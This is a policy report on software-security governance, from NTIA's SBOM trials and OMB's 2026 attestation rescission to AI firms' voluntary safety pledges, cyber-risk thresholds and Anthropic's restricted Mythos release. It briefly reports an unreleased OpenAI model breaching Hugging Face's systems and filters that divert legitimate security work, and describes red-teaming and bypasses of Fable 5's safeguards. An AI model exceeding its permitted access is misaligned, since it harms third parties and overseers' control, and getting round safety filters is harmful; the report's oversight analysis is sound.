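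A second trial added a way for makers to say whether a flaw affects a product. NTIA's *Healthcare SBOM Proof of Concept Phase II Summary* left automatic sharing and more participation by smaller organisations for a third phase. In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, hosted a presentation of the continuing work. The aims still included more participants and automated sharing, according to CISA's *Healthcare SBOM POC* (2024). Participants had also considered extending the trials to other industries, as Inside Cybersecurity's *NTIA software initiative looks to engage with other sectors* reported, but health care remained the most developed case.

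### Executive Order 14028 and the change of 2026

In May 2021, after serious attacks on software suppliers and infrastructure, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14028, which required the Commerce Department to publish the minimum elements of a software bill of materials (SBOM). The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published them that July. An SBOM should give each component's supplier, name, version and relationship to other components, in a form that computers can read. Participants in the health care trial had already treated the supplier's name and the version number as essential.

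The order also led to a wider requirement for companies that sell software to the government. NIST wrote guidance on secure software development, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies in 2022 and 2023 to obtain attestations from suppliers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). An attestation is a company's own statement that it followed the guidance when developing its software, not a list of the software's components.

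OMB cancelled the attestation requirement on 23 January 2026. Its memorandum, quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Each agency now decides what assurance to ask for, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Some suppliers had not found the old rule burdensome. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written for the industry association SAFECode, Lipner said that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's guidance anyway. That may be less true of small suppliers.

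Medical devices come under a separate law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of networked devices to supply an SBOM that meets NTIA's specifications, according to Manifest, a company that sells software for managing such lists. Hospitals have also written SBOM requirements into their purchase contracts, SC Media reported. OMB's memorandum covers software that federal agencies buy, so it removes neither requirement.

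### Why the outcomes differed

The four processes differed in whether participants shared an interest, what divided them, and who was ready to use the result.

| Process | Shared interest | Main disagreement | Who could use or enforce the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile app notices | Consumer trust in apps | What a short notice should contain | The FTC, and California's attorney general |
| Facial recognition | Little on the central question | Whether companies need permission | The FTC, but only against companies that signed up |
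| Vulnerability disclosure | Repairing flaws before attackers use them | Communication, deadlines and legal risk | Companies that chose to |
| Component lists | Knowing which devices contain a flaw | Formats and how to identify components | Hospitals, the FDA and federal buyers |

A shared interest made agreement easier, but who represented each side also mattered. In the health care trial, hospitals and device makers represented themselves. In the facial recognition talks, trade associations would not agree to a practice that, according to Bedoya, many of their leading members already followed.

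Technical disagreements are also easier to settle because people can test a format, whereas no test can decide whether a stranger should be allowed to identify someone in the street. Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, found a similar difficulty in talks outside NTIA on "Do Not Track", a browser setting that asks websites not to follow users. They interviewed participants and concluded that an engineers' standards body was poorly placed to resolve a policy conflict. After more than two years, the group had not defined "tracking".

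However, the mobile app talks also dealt with privacy, and they produced a code that most participants were willing to test. NTIA had limited those talks to transparency, which it expected everyone to support. The health care group also narrowed its task and put off choosing a single format and creating a universal system for naming components. The facial recognition group could not put off the question of permission, because that was what the consumer groups had come to discuss.

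Narrowing the task can leave out important issues. *Head in the Digital Sand* (Chester, 2013) called NTIA's privacy meetings "flawed from the outset" because they largely ignored how companies made money from personal data. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America wanted Congress to pass a basic privacy law first and let negotiators fill in the details.

Kaminski's *When the Default Is No Penalty* (2016) gives a legal reason for Grant's view. If talks fail and no law applies, companies lose nothing, so they have little reason to share what they know or accept limits. They may even see the talks as the threat, since a code would create obligations they do not otherwise have. The mobile app process fits this argument. At a conference after the vote, a lawyer advised companies to point out that California's attorney general expected privacy notices and had already sued an airline for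 not having one.

Vulnerability disclosure fits this explanation less well, since participants agreed on a template even though they faced no penalty for failing to do so. But the template required little of anyone. Writing about the device-update process, the Internet Governance Project observed that non-binding results make consensus easier but may also be less effective. The health care group had agreed by 2019, before the executive order, on how to exchange component lists, so federal purchasing cannot explain that agreement. Federal purchasing better explains what happened afterwards, when buyers and regulators gave companies outside the trial a reason to produce the lists.

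## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments of 2023 and 2024

Anyone could join the Commerce Department's talks, and some lasted more than two years. In 2023, the White House chose a quicker method for AI safety and obtained promises from a few companies at a time. That July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments on testing, security and openness. The British and South Korean governments announced a second set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its signatories also promised to state in advance what level of risk would stop them from releasing a model. Twelve companies had published such statements by the end of March 2025, but neither set of promises gave anyone the power to check whether the companies kept them.

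### The White House commitments of July 2023

The Biden administration brokered the first commitments. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

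Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, so they would never have covered the models of a company that stayed behind the leaders. From September 2023, the commitments covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the commitments, which cover cyber capabilities only briefly. Companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and said they would draw on independent experts for the external testing before major public releases. They also promised to give "significant attention" to how a model could help someone discover or exploit vulnerabilities.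 However, the text added that such capabilities could be useful for defence and might be appropriate to include. Companies therefore committed to testing for cyber capabilities but not to limiting them.

They also promised to protect model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run a model without its safeguards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) describes this as treating the weights as core intellectual property. Companies would store them securely, limit access to staff who needed it and run a programme to detect insider threats.

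Under the commitment on vulnerability reporting, the companies promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses in the companies' own AI systems, and to add those systems to their existing reward schemes for software flaws. They promised nothing about flaws that their models might find in other companies' software, which became the more urgent problem in 2026.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

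Sixteen companies signed in Seoul, including Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China (now Z.ai), G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea. Four more joined later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington research institute, suggests that the text was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

The Seoul signatories repeated the White House promises on red-teaming, weight security and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. If a company could not reduce the risk enough, it would "not develop or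 deploy a model or system at all".

That last promise went well beyond the White House text, but its force depended on where each company set its thresholds. The document containing the promise does not name cyberattacks among the severe risks. Governments would advise on thresholds "as appropriate", and companies would also consider outside test results "as appropriate".

British officials already had reason to doubt promises of access. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak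 for themselves".

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all sixteen signatories. A company received a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the disagreements, many of which arose from vague wording in the commitments.

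The mean score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, while Apple came last with 13.3. Scores were low on most of the commitments that matter for cyber-capable models:

| Commitment | Average score | What companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 53% | Every company belonged to a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
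| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven companies showed internal testing and eight external testing, but only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Vulnerability reporting | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Weight security | 23% | Most companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues found that companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results. The averages differ because Palantir scores zero in the first and full marks in the second.

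These scores measure disclosure, so they don't show which company's weights are easier to steal. A company that keeps its weights on isolated machines, limits access to 20 engineers and watches for insider threats would score zero out of three if it never wrote about these measures. Another company could score three by publishing a policy that describes them, even if it let half its staff copy the files. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. But each measure on the list was described by at least one company, so some disclosure seems possible.

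The overall mean also includes commitments that hardly applied to some signatories. The best result, 92.2 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the signatories made no models that produce either, and most of those companies still received full marks. On weight security, by contrast, some signatories scored poorly because they hardly developed models and had little to protect.

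The rubric also cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the group that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The study is more useful as evidence about accountability, because it found that seventeen months after the first signatures, a determined reader of company documents could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

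### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul promise was easier to check because each company either published a framework or did not. Anthropic had published the first one in September 2023, before the summit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three frameworks in August 2024. By mid-March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven of the 20 signatories as having no framework, while IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. Nvidia then published its framework, bringing the total to twelve by the end of March, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

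The jump from a handful to twelve around the deadline suggests that it worked, at least for publication. It had little effect on the companies that missed it. In December 2025, METR still listed the other six (01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Technology Innovation Institute) as not having published. Mistral and Z.ai had still published nothing by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, issued the company grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release open-weight models, had never signed.

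In its December 2025 edition, METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Nine set capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company has to add protections. The other three, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, set none, which the Seoul text allowed.

### How the cyber thresholds compare

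Most companies describe the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks in one of two ways: the model helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out whole attacks by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls this an emerging consensus, but the wording varies considerably. The table paraphrases the thresholds in force around the end of 2025.

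| Company | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, or find and exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them |
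| Microsoft ("high") | Give a low- to medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI ("high") | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI ("critical") | Build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |
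| Anthropic | No formal threshold, only a promise to keep studying the risk |
| xAI | No formal threshold, since outside tests put its models below a human professional |

Suppose a model lets a computer science graduate find new flaws and automates the exploits, but the graduate still has to direct the search and choose the targets. The model would probably cross Amazon's threshold and perhaps Microsoft's. It might not cross Meta's or OpenAI's, which require more automation. Two companies following their own frameworks could therefore get the same test results for the same model and make different decisions about releasing it.

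The thresholds also depend on words such as "significant" and "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote six of these frameworks, acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement to interpret such words and that this makes the frameworks hard to compare. It adds that the thresholds focus on unskilled attackers and generally cover little of the risk from well-funded state groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

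A company may decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by starting with a disaster, such as an attack on a power grid, and listing the steps an attacker would have to complete. It then tests whether the model helps with the steps where attackers usually get stuck. One kind of test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Another uses a cyber range, which simulates a whole network. In a controlled trial, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. Developers often test before and after adding safeguards, and again close to release.

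Each method has weaknesses. The solution to an exercise may have been in a model's training data, and a simulated network usually has no defenders. Companies also give their models different tools and use different tests. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks, but only two were cited by more than one member. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence but says it is still unclear which combination is enough.

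Test scores can also rise faster than companies can revise their thresholds. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and a later model scored 76 per cent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach its "high" level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised this level as vague and said that the "critical" level sounded "extremely high". But in August 2026, sixteen months after setting the "critical" level, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level.

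### Did the pledges lead to laws or delay them?

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that they let companies try out practices that legislators can later require of everyone. State laws in the United States are good evidence for this. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that includes thresholds. New York and Illinois passed similar laws. CSIS compared nine sets of rules, including the Seoul commitments, these state laws and the EU code of practice. All nine called for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks.

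The Seoul commitments may not have caused this agreement, since many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on several of the texts at once. Legislators could more easily require what companies were already doing than impose rules that might stop a release. They left out the most demanding Seoul promise, which was to withhold models in extreme cases. An early version of New York's law would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but the final version did not. New York and California also dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their laws, though Illinois kept it.

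The opposing argument is that pledges reduce the pressure for legislation by making it look as though companies have already dealt with the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give this impression even when a company changes nothing. The British government's answer to Computer Weekly fits this argument, as does the record of the US Congress, which by June 2026 had got no further than a discussion draft on frontier models. But Congress had also failed to pass cybersecurity legislation before 2013, when there was no such pledge. The European Union enacted its AI Act within weeks of the Seoul summit, and American states passed laws too. When Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in September 2024, he objected that it covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. The pledges seem to have influenced the content of the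 laws more than their timing.

The change of government in January 2025 exposed another weakness in the voluntary commitments. The White House had said in 2023 that it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but it had set up no body to monitor compliance. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place. His administration opposed state AI laws and, in December 2025, created a task force to challenge them in court. In September 2026, it turned to a voluntary accord of its own.

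The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached their limits, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, but a pause that depends on competitors is hard to reconcile with the promise not to release a model whose risks are too high.

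Legal duties seem to have led at least one company to define cyber risk more specifically. Anthropic's voluntary policy had no formal cyber threshold in 2025. By March 2026, the company had a separate compliance framework that refers to California's law and the EU's AI Act. It has two cyber levels, one for meaningful assistance to attackers and one for fully autonomous operations. Meanwhile, OpenAI said on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the Astra announcement, that it was rewriting its voluntary framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the time, a model was approaching the framework's upper limit, and OpenAI had found that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

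Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public is the clearest case of a company acting as the Seoul signatories had promised. CSIS considers the decision consistent with the commitments but notes that no authority could have compelled it and that another developer might have decided differently.

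## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. On the same day, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of several large banks about the model in a private meeting. Anthropic had designed the programme and chosen its members by itself, but by the end of the month an unnamed official had told reporters that the White House opposed the company's plan to admit more members.

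### Who got access and on what terms

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other, unnamed organisations also got access to the model. Anthropic looked for members that build or maintain widely used software, because a single fix there protects everyone who installs the update.

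Members could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and to test whether someone could break in. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At those prices, a scan that reads 100 million tokens of code and writes 10 million tokens of notes and reports costs $3,750. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

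The members would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", and the announcement mentions no duty to report to the public or to a government. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the lessons learned and the repairs it could disclose. It also suggested that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors might eventually take over the work.

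### Flaws found and flaws patched

One of the flaws that Anthropic described at launch had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Maintainers had patched that flaw, but less than 1 per cent of the thousands that the model had found had been fixed, according to *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo to clients from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

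Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days. Its update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The update does not state how many of the 10,000 flaws partners had fixed.

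Anthropic published more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model rated 6,202 findings as serious. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. When it published these figures, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

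The full counts, which cover flaws of every severity, come from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to an open-source security mailing list. The November column includes findings by other Claude models.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
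|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, the total number of Anthropic's reports rose by about 150 a week and the number of known patches by about 23 a week. In Faghani's backlog model, this means flaws were arriving more than six times as fast as maintainers repaired them. The true ratio is probably lower, because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers make without an announcement. It also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may not describe real flaws. There was also a backlog at the review stage, before reports went out. By November, the outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six, and Anthropic had not yet reported many of the flaws they confirmed.

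*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, found problems in the data by comparing the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic later lowered some of its totals because many findings were duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

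The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic's partial answer is to publish a hash of each finding, a short code computed from its full description. When the company later releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and check that the text has not changed. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

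### How large an advance the model was

Some industry experts suspected that the warnings were a marketing ploy. But David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, called the cyber warning "more on the real side", Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities in June. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they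 were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws catalogued was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws matter.

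If that is right, withholding the model mainly kept attackers from getting a better tool for writing exploits. Defenders outside the programme could have used public models to find many flaws, if they had the money for the search and people to check the results.

### The April meetings

Neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve published an account of the meeting on 7 April. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed it three days later in answer to a question on Fox News. He said the government's precautions included "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release of the model" until officials had worked out what to do. Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions with US officials about the model's capabilities but no such agreement, and it presents the decision to withhold the model as the company's own.

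Everything else known about the meeting comes from unnamed people who spoke to the press. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America at short notice. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. The officials wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. JPMorgan was the only bank among Glasswing's named partners, so the banks whose heads attended may not have had access to the model.

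At the time of the White House meeting on 17 April, Anthropic was challenging in court the Defense Department's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". The department had applied the label after the company insisted on limits to the military's use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Other agencies still wanted Mythos. The Office of Management and Budget told those that asked that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

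In a statement after this meeting, the White House called it "introductory" and "productive and constructive", and mentioned "shared approaches and protocols" for the technology. Anthropic said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed cybersecurity, AI safety and America's lead in AI. Neither statement announced a decision. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, that Bessent joined them, and that the next steps would concern other departments' use of Mythos.

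The White House also said it would continue the dialogue with Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that by 1 May, technology and cybersecurity companies and their trade groups had attended meetings that touched on a possible executive action. The article did not list the companies or describe what they had asked for.

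### The dispute over new members

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. An anonymous administration official said the White House had told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites security and computing power as the reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson denied on the record that computing power was a constraint and called the conversations with the government "collaborative".

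Five weeks later, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations access, twice the disputed number. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this to several weeks' work with partners, maintainers and the US government, and says each new member must meet security requirements before it gets access. Neither side has explained whether the government won changes to the list or to those requirements, or simply dropped its objection. The episode suggests that officials had a say in a private company's customer list before the executive order of June 2026 set up a formal procedure for choosing early users.

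### How restricted release works

At first, Anthropic picked organisations and gave them the model. By October, it had a standing procedure with published criteria, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. Applicants choose one of three tiers, and Glasswing's members move into the highest.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
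| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None, as the US government takes part in each review |

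Vetting starts with an identity check, for which an individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also show that they do red-team work. A testing firm can cite a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and a sample of recent work.

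Anyone who took over a vetted account would get the same access as its owner, so the programme also sets rules for account security. Organisations with Red Team Access must use phishing-resistant logins, replace the keys that connect their programs to the model at least every seven days, and run background checks on staff. They attest to these measures themselves, so this part of the vetting depends on their honesty.

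Separate programs called classifiers then filter an approved user's requests and block dangerous ones. Each tier loosens these filters by a different amount, but all tiers prohibit mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage. Dangerous requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because a defender may need a working exploit to confirm that a patch stops it, and an attacker could use the same exploit. Anthropic warns approved users that the filters will sometimes block legitimate work.

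Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that vetting and filters miss. Anthropic keeps customers' data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access. Keeping the data is awkward for banks and software makers, whose requests may contain secret code and descriptions of unpatched flaws. Some organisations are exempt for internal use, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data on cloud systems they control.

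In August, Anthropic added a way to use the model's results without direct access to it, through security products that run the model in the background (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A hospital's staff might see a list of suggested patches, for example, but have no text box for requesting an exploit. This reduces the number of people who can try to get harmful output from the model, but it also limits users to tasks that the products' designers foresaw.

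### OpenAI's verified defenders and the release of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI released its strongest model to everyone with safeguards, then loosened them for vetted users. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure can preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses the fewest requests.

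OpenAI illustrates the levels with a published flaw in a common web component. By default, the model refuses to write a working exploit and offers help with detection and repair. If the user is a verified defender, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. It refuses to run the exploit against a live address even for a verified defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and breaks into a test service. OpenAI trained that version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable. OpenAI's vetting therefore determines how much help a user gets from a broadly available model, whereas only Glasswing's members could use their model at all.

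Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to ForkLog (2026), Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. A filter in Fable 5 passes requests about high-risk cyber or biology topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the filters were deliberately cautious and would divert some legitimate security work. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) points out that selective access also has a commercial use, because it lets the two companies sell powerful models while keeping the most dangerous capabilities from most customers.

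Releasing a model behind filters carries the risk that someone will get past them, as Anthropic had told Fable 5's users. The company expected people to find narrow bypasses, which unlock a particular answer, and eventually perhaps a universal one, which would unlock most of the model's cyber abilities. To detect attempts, it relied on monitoring and on keeping customer data for 30 days.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both new models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no specific reasons, but that officials seemed to have learned of a bypass. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and thought the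 technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Without the government's account, it is hard to judge whether the order was an overreaction. The order showed that Anthropic and the government had not agreed beforehand on how serious a bypass would justify a recall. By late August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again and extending it to more customers.

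### Who had to wait

The order of admission favoured large American technology companies. Few power, water and health care organisations were in the first group, and most had to wait until June. The June group came from more than 15 countries. It included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*. Individual researchers and small security teams could not apply for a Mythos model under the published tiers until October.

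Anthropic justifies this order by arguing that flaws in shared software endanger the most people. For most of the organisations that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Small utilities that install a patch for a Windows flaw also benefit, without needing the model themselves.

Some small operators run unusual equipment that no Glasswing member makes, so they gained little from the first round. Organisations that waited for access also had less time to prepare before other companies had similar systems. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said in April that this would happen within months, and an organisation that gained access in October had already lost six of them. Access also became a commercial advantage. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the model before the June expansion, and lobbying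 is easier for a large security company than for a small rival.

The programme created work for open-source maintainers whether or not they had access to the model, which they could apply for through a separate scheme. The first round of funding set aside up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in cash for open-source security organisations. Human review was the bottleneck, and only the cash could pay for people's time. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for its models to support open-source security, including patching. Maintainers can use these credits to help write patches, but not to pay volunteers to review them.

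Foreign institutions' access depended on decisions in Washington as well as at Anthropic. The June order cut them off regardless of how carefully Anthropic had vetted them. A European bank that builds its defences on such a model therefore has to plan for losing access suddenly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, concluded that AI developers and their customers should consider controls for checking users' nationality.

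### The law and procedure of private briefings

A month after Bessent and Powell met the bankers, they attended a private session of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators. US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on May 6, 2026* (2026) lists the topics and all 13 members present, and notes that the council approved the minutes of its previous meeting. The bank briefing on 7 April produced no such public record.

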